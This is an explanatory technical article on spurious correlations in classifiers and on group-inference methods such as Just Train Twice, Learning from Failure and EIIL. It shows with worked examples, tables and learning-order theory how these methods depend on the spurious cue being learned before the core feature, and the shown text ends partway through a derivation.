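# Benchmarks where core features are easier to learn than spurious cues

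## Core features, spurious cues and the groups they create

A spurious correlation is a link between a property of the input and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold where the model is later used. A classifier that relies on this link can score well on average and still fail badly on examples where the link breaks. Some remedies look for those examples among the mistakes a network makes early in training. These methods assume that the network learns the misleading property before the intended one. On some datasets, the network learns the intended property first or learns the two in no clear order, so its early mistakes point to other kinds of examples, such as those that are hard to read or mislabeled.

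### Coloured digits

Researchers often study spurious cues by colouring the digits in MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. In a simple version used in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026), the classifier has to distinguish low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). In the training set, 95% of the low digits are red and 95% of the high digits are blue. In the test set, colour carries no information about whether a digit is low or high.

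The shape of the digit is the core feature, the property that ought to settle the label. Colour is the spurious cue: it goes with the label in training but need not do so in use. A red 3 and a blue 8 are aligned examples, because the cue points to the right label. A blue 3 and a red 8 are conflicting examples, because it points to the wrong one. The correlation strength is the share of training examples on which cue and label agree, here 95%. A group is the set of examples that share one combination of label and cue value, so there are four groups. With 10,000 training images, half of them low, the groups look like this:

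| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Low digit | 4,750 (aligned) | 250 (conflicting) |
| High digit | 250 (conflicting) | 4,750 (aligned) |

A classifier that looks only at colour is right on 95% of images like those in the training set and on none of the images in the two conflicting groups. A classifier that looks only at shape and misreads one digit in ten, whatever the colour, scores 90% on average and in every group. The colour classifier has the higher average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, is 0%, compared with 90% for the shape classifier.

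Standard training sides with the average. Its technical name is empirical risk minimization (ERM), and it adjusts the network to minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the network's output for example $i$, $y_i$ is the label and $\ell$ is a loss that grows as the two diverge. The 500 conflicting images make up a twentieth of that sum, and nothing in it distinguishes them from the rest.

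### The datasets that most papers use

Five datasets recur throughout the literature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the first and defined the usual groups for the next two.

- Waterbirds asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, the cue is a water or land background, and the smallest group is waterbirds on land, with 56 of 4,795 training images.
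- CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, asks whether a person's hair is blond, the cue is gender, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, the cue is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence, and the smallest group is entailment with negation, with 1,521 of 206,175.
- CivilComments asks whether an online comment is toxic, the cue is a mention of any of eight demographic identities, and of the 16 overlapping groups the one on which standard training does worst makes up 0.9% of the training data, by the count of Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*.
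- Colored MNIST, in the ten-digit and ten-colour version of Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, asks for the digit, the cue is its colour, and at the highest correlation strength (99.5%) each pairing of a digit with one particular wrong colour holds about 0.06% of that digit's images.

Sagawa and colleagues found that networks given standard training reached average test accuracies of 97.3% on Waterbirds, 94.8% on CelebA and 82.5% on MultiNLI, but only 60.0%, 41.1% and 65.7% on the worst group. The same networks classified at least 99.9% of the *training* examples correctly, even in the worst group. They had fitted the conflicting training examples without learning a rule that carried over to new ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from a network's training mistakes, because a fully trained network makes hardly any.

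### Why researchers guess the groups

When the groups are known, training can target the worst one directly. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) does this by replacing the average in the formula above with the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst. Liu and colleagues compared it with standard training tuned for worst-group accuracy, and found that group DRO raised that accuracy from 72.6% to 91.4% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 88.9% on CelebA.

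Training with groups requires a group label on every training example. For comment moderation, somebody has to mark every identity that each comment mentions. Annotators can only label a cue that someone has already identified. Nam and colleagues point out that annotators also need to understand the cue clearly, and that finding an unsuspected cue takes even more work. In their example, researchers had to synthesize images that combine the shape of one thing with the surface texture of another to establish that image classifiers rely on texture where people rely on shape.

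Group inference means guessing the group of each training example when no group labels exist. A common approach is to train a first network, the identification model, and collect the training examples it gets wrong. A second round of training uses these errors as a proxy for the conflicting examples and gives them extra weight. Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure both broadly follow this approach, though Learning from Failure uses the size of the first network's losses instead of a fixed list of errors.

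### The assumption about order, and its reverse

The recipe ought to work well on the red and blue digits. Solid colour fills much of the image and is easy to extract, so after brief training the network has learned little beyond "red means low", which makes this a cue-first setting. It gets the 9,500 aligned images right and the 500 conflicting ones wrong, so the error set matches the conflicting examples without anyone having to label colours.

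Liu and colleagues also observe that networks with limited capacity or limited training tend to fit the groups that follow an easy spurious correlation and miss the others. They leave open why this happens, but early-stopping results from another paper bear on the question. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training early, the network correctly classified 86.2% of the Waterbirds training images but only 7.1% of those in the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 91.3% and 14.2%. The gap was much narrower on MultiNLI, at 91.5% and 78.6%. The comparison is rough because the stopping points differ. Still, the network already classified most examples correctly even in the worst MultiNLI group, so a set of its errors collected at that point would leave those examples out.

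Much theoretical work assumes that spurious cues are easier to learn than core features. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) models the core information as high-dimensional and hard to learn, and the feature that sets the group as low-dimensional and simpler. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) argue that methods of this family assume the cue and the core feature are learned in separate phases, with the cue first, and that this is generally incorrect. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) calls the assumption that networks learn spurious features faster "tenuous", even though its own theorem concerns a case where the shortcut does get priority.

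The reverse case, a core-first setting, uses the same coloured digits but with the colour reduced to a faint tint on grey. Colour still agrees with the label 95% of the time, but shape is now easier to learn. After the same short spell of training, the network classifies most digits by shape, whether they are reddish or bluish. If it still gets 400 images wrong, they will be 4s that look like 9s, 3s that look like 8s, and mislabelled images. If colour plays no part in those mistakes, about 20 of the 400 will be conflicting examples, the same 5% as in a random draw. The second round of training would then put its extra weight on 380 aligned images and 20 conflicting ones.

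Nam and colleagues found that a spurious cue harms a network only when it is easier to learn than the core feature, and they called the harmless kind "benign". Their method therefore needs a person to say whether the cue in a given dataset is harmful. In intermediate cases, a network learns both features at once and the error set is a mixture.

### Ease, predictiveness and rarity

In the original red and blue digits, colour is easy to learn, colour predicts the label well, and blue 3s are rare. Because these three facts occur together, people often treat them as one, so they start an argument from one and end up claiming another.

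A feature is easy to learn when a network can readily extract it from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this availability and distinguishes it from predictivity, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label. In one experiment, each image contains a circle and a square, with the square's colour as the core feature and the circle's colour as the spurious cue. When both features were 90% predictive, a ResNet-18 (a common image classifier) relied more on the circle's colour as the researchers made the circle larger, and therefore more available, relative to the square. With the size ratio fixed at four, the network relied on the circle's colour more than an ideal classifier would, even when that colour was the less predictive feature.

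How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the model as well as the data. Hermann and colleagues found that linear models showed little of this bias, that a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and that depth made it worse. Researchers also disagree about how to measure ease. Qiu and colleagues list measures based on the number of linear pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes and the amount of noise on a one-bit feature, but they use the amount of computation gradient-based training needs to learn the feature. A cue that is easier by one measure may not be easier by another.

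Predictiveness is simpler to measure. When the label and feature both take the values +1 and −1, Lim and colleagues score the feature by the average product of feature and label. On the coloured digits, shape scores 1 if wrong labels are ignored, and colour scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. This score can't be used to tell which feature is spurious. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that in RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors performing emotions, surface visual features carried roughly as much information about the label as the expression features that should determine it.

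The share of examples that conflict with the cue is one minus the correlation strength, but how rare a group is also depends on the size of its class. In Waterbirds, 5% of each class conflicts with the cue, yet waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the data because waterbirds are the minority class. Absolute numbers matter as well. 5% of 10,000 images is 500, but 5% of 200 is ten, and a network learns little about blue digits from ten examples. In one of Sagawa and colleagues' Waterbirds models, trained with full knowledge of the groups, accuracy fell by 15.4 percentage points from training to test in the smallest group and by 1.0 in the largest. Poor worst-group accuracy may therefore come from scarcity, so it is weak evidence that the network learned the cue first. The rarest group also doesn't always have the lowest accuracy. On MultiNLI the smallest group is entailment with negation,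 where Liu and colleagues' standard model scored 80.4%, but the same model scored 67.9% on neutral pairs with negation.

An error set can over-represent a rare label even when the spurious cue isn't causing the errors. On CelebA, blond women are aligned examples, yet Liu and colleagues found them in the error set 5.42 times as often as in the training data. Women who are not blond are conflicting examples, but they appeared at a hundredth of their usual rate. Liu and colleagues suspect label imbalance, since only 15% of the people in the dataset are blond. On CivilComments, every toxic group was over-represented about 8.5 times and every non-toxic group appeared at less than a tenth of its usual rate, whichever identity the comments mentioned.

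A condition from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) helps to hold the three apart. In a simplified model of a network, the cue grows faster than the core feature at the start of training when

$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c,$$

where $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the strengths of the cue and the core feature in the input and $\alpha$ is the correlation strength. At $\alpha=0.95$ the bracket is 0.90, the same number as the score for colour above. Set the strength of shape to 1 and four versions of the coloured digits come out as follows (the strengths are invented for illustration):

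| Version | Strength of colour | Correlation strength | Conflicting images | Left side of the condition | Faster at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid colour | 3 | 95% | 500 of 10,000 | 2.7 | Colour |
| Faint tint | 0.5 | 95% | 500 of 10,000 | 0.45 | Shape |
| Solid colour, loose link | 3 | 60% | 4,000 of 10,000 | 0.6 | Shape |
| Solid colour, small dataset | 3 | 95% | 10 of 200 | 2.7 | Colour |

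The faint tint is exactly as predictive as the solid colour, and its conflicting images are as rare, but with the tint the network learns the core feature before the cue instead of after it. In this model, a cue weaker than the core feature cannot be learned first at any correlation strength, because the bracket never exceeds 1. The learning order is the same in the small dataset as in the large one, and the small dataset has ten conflicting images for the network to learn from.

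These factors will not be this separate in real networks. In Lim and colleagues' analysis, linear networks learn a feature faster when it marks out a larger cluster of training examples, so raising the correlation strength can make a cue easier to learn as well as more predictive.

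## How Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure read training errors

Just Train Twice (JTT) is the simplest way to turn a network's training mistakes into a guess about groups. It has two stages.

1. Train an identification model $\hat f_{\mathrm{id}}$ with standard training for $T$ epochs (passes over the data), then collect its error set, $E=\{(x_i,y_i):\hat f_{\mathrm{id}}(x_i)\neq y_i\}$.
2. Train a second network on a dataset that contains each example in $E$ $\lambda$ times and every other example once.

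The second network therefore minimizes

$$\lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(f(x),y)+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(f(x),y).$$

Neither stage uses information about the cue. JTT needs group labels only to choose $T$ and $\lambda$. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept those that gave the highest worst-group accuracy on a small validation set with group labels. They chose $\lambda=100$ on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 6 on both text datasets. With these settings, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA.

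The validation set also limits the harm from a useless error set. JTT with $\lambda=1$ is standard training, so with enough group-labelled validation data, tuning should never pick a model much worse than standard training. Someone with no group labels lacks this protection and has to rely on the error set.

### Counting the conflicting examples

How far that trust is justified depends on two error rates. Let $c$ be the share of conflicting examples in the training set, and let $e_c$ and $e_a$ be the identification model's error rates on conflicting and aligned examples. Out of $n$ examples, the model gets $nc\,e_c$ conflicting ones and $n(1-c)e_a$ aligned ones wrong. The conflicting share of the error set is

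$$s=\frac{c\,e_c}{c\,e_c+(1-c)\,e_a}.$$

Dividing by $c$ gives the enrichment:

$$\frac{s}{c}=\frac{e_c}{c\,e_c+(1-c)\,e_a}.$$

Enrichment is the error rate on conflicting examples divided by the model's overall error rate. If $e_c=e_a$, enrichment is 1, regardless of how rare conflicting examples are or how many mistakes the model makes. If the model gets only conflicting examples wrong, enrichment reaches its maximum, $1/c$. Enrichment falls below 1 when conflicting examples are easier than the others, and JTT then strengthens the spurious correlation.

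Take 1,000 training examples, 950 aligned and 50 conflicting, and count each error 20 times in the second stage.

| Errors of the identification model | Aligned errors | Conflicting errors | Enrichment | Aligned weight | Conflicting weight | Conflicting share after upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly the conflicting examples | 0 | 50 | 20 | 950 | 1,000 | 51% |
| 10% of each group | 95 | 5 | 1 | 2,755 | 145 | 5% |
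| 8% of aligned, 30% of conflicting | 76 | 15 | 3.3 | 2,394 | 335 | 12% |

If 10% of each group is misclassified and each misclassified example counts 20 times, the aligned group's total weight is 855 + 95 × 20 = 2,755 and the conflicting group's is 45 + 5 × 20 = 145.

When the errors are exactly the conflicting examples, colour and label agree in 49% of the weighted data. In a two-class task, that makes colour almost useless to the second network, which has to use shape. When the error rate is the same for conflicting and non-conflicting examples, colour still agrees with the label 95% of the time, as it did before upweighting, although 100 images now carry 2,000 of the 2,900 units of weight.

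Reweighting helps less in the mixed case than an enrichment of 3.3 suggests, because the cue is still right on 88% of the weighted data. Raising $\lambda$ to 100 increases the conflicting examples' share of the weighted data only to 15%, and no value of $\lambda$ can raise it above their share of the error set, which is 15 out of 91, or 16.5%.

Qiu and colleagues deliberately created a mixed case. Their core feature and cue were both "staircase" functions of a string of binary inputs, which a network learns one term at a time, so it makes progress on both features at once. They compared the inferred and true conflicting examples using the Jaccard score, the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in either. The mixed case in the table scores 15/126, or 0.12. On the staircase data, the score never reached 0.5, and upweighting the inferred examples did not raise worst-group accuracy.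 JTT found the conflicting examples when the cue was far simpler than the core feature. The data is constructed, but the result shows that group inference can fail even when the cue is somewhat easier, if the network doesn't finish learning the cue before starting on the core feature.

### The weights in Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure (LfF) replaces the fixed list of errors with a weight that changes throughout training. It trains a biased network, $B$, alongside a second network, $D$, and keeps only $D$. For each batch of examples, LfF does the following.

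1. Update $B$ with the generalized cross-entropy loss, which favours examples that $B$ already gets right.
2. Compute a weight for each example from the losses of $B$ and $D$.
3. Update $D$ with the ordinary cross-entropy loss multiplied by that weight.

If $p$ is the probability that $B$ gives to the label, the ordinary loss is $\mathrm{CE}=-\log p$ and the generalized loss is

$$\mathrm{GCE}=\frac{1-p^q}{q}.$$

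As $q$ approaches 0 this becomes the ordinary loss. For larger $q$ the difference lies in the gradient:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{GCE}}{\partial\theta}=p^q\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial\theta}.$$

Nam and colleagues used $q=0.7$. Suppose the network gives the label a probability $p$ of 0.05 on one example and 0.99 on another. The ordinary gradient on the label's output score has size $1-p$, which is 0.95 for the first example and 0.01 for the second. The gradient is therefore 95 times as large for the first example, which is how standard training eventually fits it. The factor $p^{0.7}$ is 0.12 for the first example and 0.99 for the second, so multiplying by it cuts the ratio to about 12. The gradient is now largest for half-learned examples, with $p$ around 0.4, and examples that start with a low $p$ tend to stay low.

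This strengthens $B$'s reliance on whichever feature is easier for it to learn. $B$ becomes a colour classifier if that feature is colour, but if it is shape, $B$ becomes a shape classifier and learns little from images whose shapes are hard to classify.

The weight for the second network is

$$W=\frac{\mathrm{CE}_B}{\mathrm{CE}_B+\mathrm{CE}_D}.$$

The relative difficulty score is close to 1 when $B$ has a much larger loss than $D$ and close to 0 when $B$ has a much smaller one. Nam and colleagues used running averages of the losses to make the score more stable. The probabilities below are invented.

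| Case | Probability from $B$ | Probability from $D$ | $\mathrm{CE}_B$ | $\mathrm{CE}_D$ | $W$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue first, conflicting example | 0.05 | 0.6 | 3.00 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Cue first, aligned example | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Core first, clear example from either group | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Core first, mislabelled example that $D$ has begun to memorize | 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.61 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

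In the cue-first case, a conflicting example has about 20 times the weight of an aligned one. If 5% of the examples conflict, they make up 51% of the total weight, the same as in the JTT example.

When both networks have learned the core feature equally well, $W$ is 0.5 everywhere and $D$ trains as usual with its loss halved. This is harmless, but it lasts only while the two networks fit the images equally well. The generalized loss makes $B$ slower to fit mislabelled images, while $D$ has the ordinary loss and can memorize them. As $D$ memorizes them, their weights rise to the level that conflicting images have in the cue-first case.

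LfF depends heavily on its first network, $B$, not learning the core feature. On Colored MNIST with a correlation strength of 99%, LfF reached 74.0% accuracy on balanced test data, against 50.3% for standard training. When Nam and colleagues trained $B$ with the ordinary loss instead, LfF's accuracy fell to 49.9%. A network trained with the ordinary loss classified about half of the conflicting images correctly, so it had learned something about digits as well as colours. Partly learning the core feature was enough to eliminate LfF's gain, even though colour is plainly the easier feature in this dataset.

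### Splitting the data with EIIL

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from a different family of methods. Invariant learning needs data from several environments, such as photographs from several hospitals, and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in all of them. If $\Phi(x)$ is what a model extracts from the input, the requirement for two environments $e_1$ and $e_2$ is

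$$\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,e_1]=\mathbb{E}[y\mid\Phi(x)=h,e_2]\quad\text{for every }h.$$

Their method (EIIL) supplies environments when nobody has recorded any. It has three steps.

1. Train a reference model $\tilde\Phi$, usually with standard training, and freeze it.
2. Give each training example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and adjust these probabilities until the reference model violates the requirement as badly as possible.
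3. Train a new model with an invariant learner on the resulting environments, or with group DRO, treating them as groups.

For step 2, EIIL multiplies the reference model's output by a number $w$ and defines a loss for each environment:

$$\tilde R^e(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell\big(w\,\tilde\Phi(x_i),y_i\big).$$

It then chooses the $q_i$ that maximize the size of the gradient $\nabla_w\tilde R^e$ at $w=1$. A large gradient means the model's confidence doesn't suit that environment, because scaling its outputs up or down would quickly reduce the loss.

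Suppose the reference model uses only colour and is 95% sure that a red digit is low. One environment gets all the aligned images and the other gets all the conflicting ones. Every red digit is then low in the first environment, so the model should be more confident there, and high in the second, so it should reverse its answer. An invariant learner given these two environments can't rely on colour, because colour predicts opposite labels in them.

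Proposition 1 in the paper makes this precise for binary features and labels. If two environments differ in how often the label agrees with the cue, a reference model that uses only the cue violates the requirement most. If the representation uses only the cue, the split that violates the requirement most puts the examples on which cue and label agree in one environment and the rest in the other. For a reference model that mixes the cue and the core feature, Creager and colleagues say EIIL may still find a useful split, but this is not guaranteed. It did so on Waterbirds, where it worked better with reference models that they had not fully trained.

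If EIIL's reference model uses only shape, then by the same reasoning the worst split puts images whose shape agrees with the label in one environment and images whose shape disagrees in the other. The second environment then consists largely of mislabelled digits. Shape has opposite relationships to the label in the two environments, so the invariant learner has to drop it, even though it is the core feature. The learner may well keep colour, the spurious cue, since colour can agree with the recorded label equally often in both environments.

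Creager and colleagues observed a failure of this kind on a two-class version of Colored MNIST, in which colour agrees with the label on 85% of training images and 10% of test images. The dataset normally has a quarter of its labels flipped, so shape agrees with the label only 75% of the time. Standard training learned colour and scored 13.8% on the test set, while EIIL scored 68.4%, close to the 75% maximum for a shape classifier. When they flipped fewer than 10% of the labels, standard training learned shape and did well, and EIIL failed. When they replaced the reference model with a hand-coded colour classifier, EIIL did well at every noise level. The reference model was therefore responsible for the failure, since the data and the rest of the algorithm stayed the same. However, lowering the label noise made shape more predictive than colour, so the experiment can't show what happens when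 a core feature is easier to learn but not more predictive.

EIIL and JTT can also produce the same groups. For large datasets, Creager and colleagues use a faster version of step 2 that sorts examples by the reference model's confidence and separates the two labels within each confidence level. On CivilComments, the resulting groups were exactly the reference model's errors and non-errors.

### Errors in a core-first setting

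The effect of giving extra weight to images that a shape-first network gets wrong depends on the kind of image. For correctly labelled digits in unusual handwriting, the extra weight may improve the second network's accuracy on similar handwriting. For a scrawl that two people would read differently, it pushes the network towards a confident prediction even though the image is ambiguous. For a mislabelled image, it trains the network towards the wrong label.

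Upweighting can greatly increase the share of weight on mislabelled images. In the example where JTT's identification model gets 10% of each group wrong, suppose that 30 of the 100 errors are mislabelled images. They make up 3% of the original data but 600 of the 2,900 units of weight, or 21%. Shape therefore agrees with the label on 79% of the weighted data, down from 97% of the original data. If colour agrees with the recorded label as often on the mislabelled images as elsewhere, it still agrees 95% of the time, so the upweighting makes colour more predictive than shape. JTT can therefore do harm here by encouraging the second network to use a cue that the first one did not use.

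Real error sets contain wrong labels. Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, applied JTT to MultiNLI and to FEVER, a dataset where a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. In one FEVER example, the claim is that a song came out in 1968, the evidence dates it to 1998, and the label is "supports". The first network predicted "refutes", which is correct, so JTT would count the example as an error and give the wrong label extra weight when training the second network.

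Chen and colleagues flagged examples whose internal representations lay unusually far from the average for their class, and removed them from the error set before upweighting. They found 24 annotation errors among 100 flagged FEVER examples, against 1 among 100 unflagged ones. On MultiNLI the counts were 10 and 4. Removing the outliers raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 75.5% to 77.3%. On FEVER it raised average accuracy from 86.8% to 87.4% but barely changed worst-group accuracy. The gains are small, and they attribute them only partly to wrong labels. Few of the removed examples came from the groups that improved, so any effect must have come through changes in the boundaries between classes.

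Ahn and Yun (2022) ran a controlled test with larger amounts of label noise in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*. They replaced a share of the training labels with random ones in Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, the label is the object in a photograph and the cue is a type of image corruption, such as blur. The table gives accuracy on balanced test data.

| Method | Colored MNIST, 1% conflicting, 10% noise | Colored MNIST, 5% conflicting, 50% noise | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 1% conflicting, 10% noise | Corrupted CIFAR-10, 5% conflicting, 50% noise |
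|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 39.2% | 70.1% | 25.4% | 31.9% |
| JTT | 63.2% | 77.2% | 23.8% | 24.5% |
| LfF | 29.9% | 58.0% | 24.5% | 29.7% |
| EIIL | 24.5% | 42.3% | 20.3% | 22.7% |

LfF and EIIL did worse than standard training in all four columns, although in a few cases the gap is within the spread between runs. These are cue-first datasets, which ought to suit the methods, but mislabelled images far outnumber conflicting ones. Colored MNIST has 54,000 training images in this setup, so if 1% are conflicting, there are 540 of them. Randomly replacing 10% of the labels gives about 4,900 images a wrong digit, since one random label in ten happens to be right. Even if the identification model used only colour, its error set would contain roughly ten mislabelled images for each correctly labelled conflicting one. Conflicting images would be about ten times as common in the error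 set as in the training data, but most of the error set would still be noise.

JTT's success on Colored MNIST is the exception. It may succeed there because random labels contradict both colour and shape, so giving them extra weight doesn't favour colour, while the 500 or so correctly labelled conflicting images still favour shape. This would not hold for data where the cue matches the recorded label even when that label is wrong.

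When Ahn and Yun plotted the scores that JTT and LfF assign, the scores of correctly labelled conflicting images overlapped with those of mislabelled aligned images. The two groups separated much better when scored by the entropy of the network's prediction, which measures how undecided the network is and doesn't use the label. Methods for cleaning up noisy labels also confuse the two groups. JTT and LfF emphasize examples with a large early loss, whereas noisy-label methods treat them as probable mistakes and discard them or reduce their weight. The noisy-label methods that Ahn and Yun tested removed nearly all the mislabelled images, along with many of the conflicting ones.

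Something similar can happen within a single run of JTT, even when the network learns the cue first. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues updated the error set during the second stage, using the second network's own mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs, but fell to 72.1% with updates every 20 epochs and 77.1% with updates every 10. They leave the reason open, but a natural explanation is that the second network has begun to recognize birds, so its mistakes are no longer concentrated on birds with the wrong background.

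### When conflicting examples are hard for another reason

Conflicting examples can also be harder than aligned ones even when the network ignores the cue. Suppose the blue low digits and red high digits come from a scanner that blurs images. A network that uses only shape might then get 8% of the aligned images and 30% of the conflicting ones wrong. These error rates match the mixed case above, so JTT produces the same enrichment of 3.3 and weighted share of 12%.

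The upweighting may well help, because the second network gets more practice on blurred digits and the worst groups are the blurred ones. But any improvement would not come from breaking a reliance on colour, because there was none. Someone who saw only the enrichment and the rise in worst-group accuracy could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network had learned colour first. The benefit would also be limited, because repeating the same 15 blurred images 20 times adds no new examples of blur.

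JTT's success on the standard datasets comes partly from something other than finding conflicting examples. When Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight only the conflicting examples, worst-group accuracy was 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT's 86.7% and 81.1%. If JTT worked only by approximating this method, it should not have done better. Part of the difference comes from rare labels, which the error set also over-represents. Removing waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by 6 percentage points, even though these are aligned examples.

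In another test on Waterbirds, Just Train Twice replaced every image in the error set with a random image from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. The difficulty of individual images therefore mattered little in this test, and nearly all the benefit came from the proportions of the four groups in the error set. If every group had the same error rate, those proportions would match the training set's.

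## Theory of which feature a network learns first

Whether the groups have equal error rates early in training depends on which feature the network has learned. Several papers mathematically derive the order in which small networks trained on artificial data learn features. Their theorems mostly concern spurious cues that are easier to learn than the core feature, but the underlying formulas often also cover the case where the core feature is easier.

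### Three meanings of "easier"

Adding noise to a feature makes it harder to learn. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) gave each training example 100 core numbers and 100 cue numbers. Each core number is the label (+1 or −1) plus random noise with variance 100, and each cue number is the cue's value (+1 or −1) plus random noise with variance 1. The cue and label agree on 90% of the 3,000 training examples.

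These variances make the cue both less noisy and more predictive than the core feature in the training data. Averaging the 100 core numbers cuts the noise from ten times the signal to about the size of the signal, so a classifier based on that average is right about 84% of the time. Averaging the cue numbers gives the cue's value almost without error, so a classifier based on the cue is right on 90% of the training data.

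Sagawa and colleagues explain their results by the number of examples a model has to memorize, since they regard the two features as equally easy to estimate. A model that relies on the cue has to memorize the 300 conflicting examples, while one that relies on the core feature has to memorize the roughly 480 examples whose core values point to the wrong label. They suggest that training favours the solution that requires less memorization. In their simulations, large models did worse than small ones on the worst group only when the core feature was at least as noisy as the cue. When the cue was noisy enough and conflicting examples were common enough, larger models did better on the worst group. These results are for models at the end of training, so they don't show which feature the models learned first.

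Other papers measure how easy a feature is to learn by its signal strength. They represent each feature as a vector in the input, and a longer vector produces larger gradients. In the coloured digits, solid colour has a longer vector than a faint tint.

Qiu and colleagues measure ease by computation, which their model lets them vary while the core feature continues to predict the label perfectly.

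### Parity functions and the first gradient

In Qiu and colleagues' Boolean model, each input is a string of $n$ bits, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of $c$ of these bits, the cue is the product of $s$ other bits, and the remaining bits are irrelevant. Such a product is called a parity function, and its degree is the number of bits in it.

If the core feature has degree 4, the core bits (+1, −1, −1, +1) give the label +1, and flipping any one of them changes the label to −1. Someone who knew only three of the four bits could only guess the label. The network can't build up the feature from partial successes, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the degree.

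The degrees $c$ and $s$ determine how hard the features are to learn. The cue matches the label with probability $\lambda$, the correlation strength.

Lemma 1 in the paper describes the gradient on a network with one hidden layer before it has learned anything. It compares the gradient on a relevant bit's weight with the gradient on an irrelevant bit's weight. Leaving out the sign, the gaps are

$$G_{\text{cue}}=\left(\lambda-\tfrac12\right)(\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}),\qquad G_{\text{core}}=\tfrac12(\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}).$$

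Here $\xi_k$ is the correlation between a majority vote of all $n$ bits and the product of $k$ of them. The majority vote appears because a hidden unit whose weights all equal 1 switches on when most bits are +1. The gradient on bit $j$'s weight depends on the average product of the label and bit $j$ over the strings that switch the unit on.

- If $j$ is a core bit, it cancels out of the label, and the product of the other $c-1$ core bits remains. This gives $\xi_{c-1}$.
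- If $j$ is irrelevant, multiplying by it leaves a product of $c+1$ bits. This gives $\xi_{c+1}$.
- If $j$ is a cue bit, the same reasoning applies with $s$ in place of $c$, but the label matches the cue only part of the time. The average product of label and cue is $2\lambda-1$, which shrinks the gap by that factor.

Dividing one gap by the other gives

$$\frac{G_{\text{cue}}}{G_{\text{core}}}=(2\lambda-1)\,\frac{\xi_{s-1}-\xi_{s+1}}{\xi_{c-1}-\xi_{c+1}}.$$

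When the degrees are equal, the fraction on the right is 1 and the cue's signal is $2\lambda-1$ times the core feature's. At $\lambda=0.95$ that is 0.9, so the core feature's signal is slightly stronger at the start of training. This follows by arithmetic from the informal version of a lemma about initialization, but Qiu and colleagues don't state it as a result. Their formal setup assumes $s$ is much smaller than $c$, although the gradient calculation doesn't seem to need this.

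Changing the degree has a much larger effect, because the size of $\xi_k$ falls by a factor of roughly $n$ each time $k$ rises by two. The table gives the ratio for strings of 51 bits, calculated from the exact correlations for a majority vote.

| Core degree | Cue degree | Cue signal ÷ core signal, $\lambda=0.95$ | Cue signal ÷ core signal, $\lambda=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 42 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
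| 2 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

In the first row, the cue would have the larger signal even if it agreed with the label only 52% of the time. In the other two rows, the cue would not have the larger signal at any correlation strength below 100%.

A larger first gradient doesn't guarantee that the network goes on to learn the feature. Qiu and colleagues adapt an existing theorem on parity functions to show that a network trained one layer at a time learns the spurious cue first when the cue's degree is far below the core feature's. They give no matching theorem for a core feature of much lower degree, but one seems likely to hold because the task would then be close to learning an ordinary low-degree parity with a weak distraction added.

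### Conditions on signal strength

The factor $2\lambda-1$ also appears in the condition $\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c$ from *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, which writes the correlation strength as $\alpha$. In that paper's derivation, which is easier to follow, one part of the network processes the core feature and a separate part processes the cue. Before training, the network's output on average favours neither label for any example, so each example pulls the output towards its own label with the same average strength of ½.

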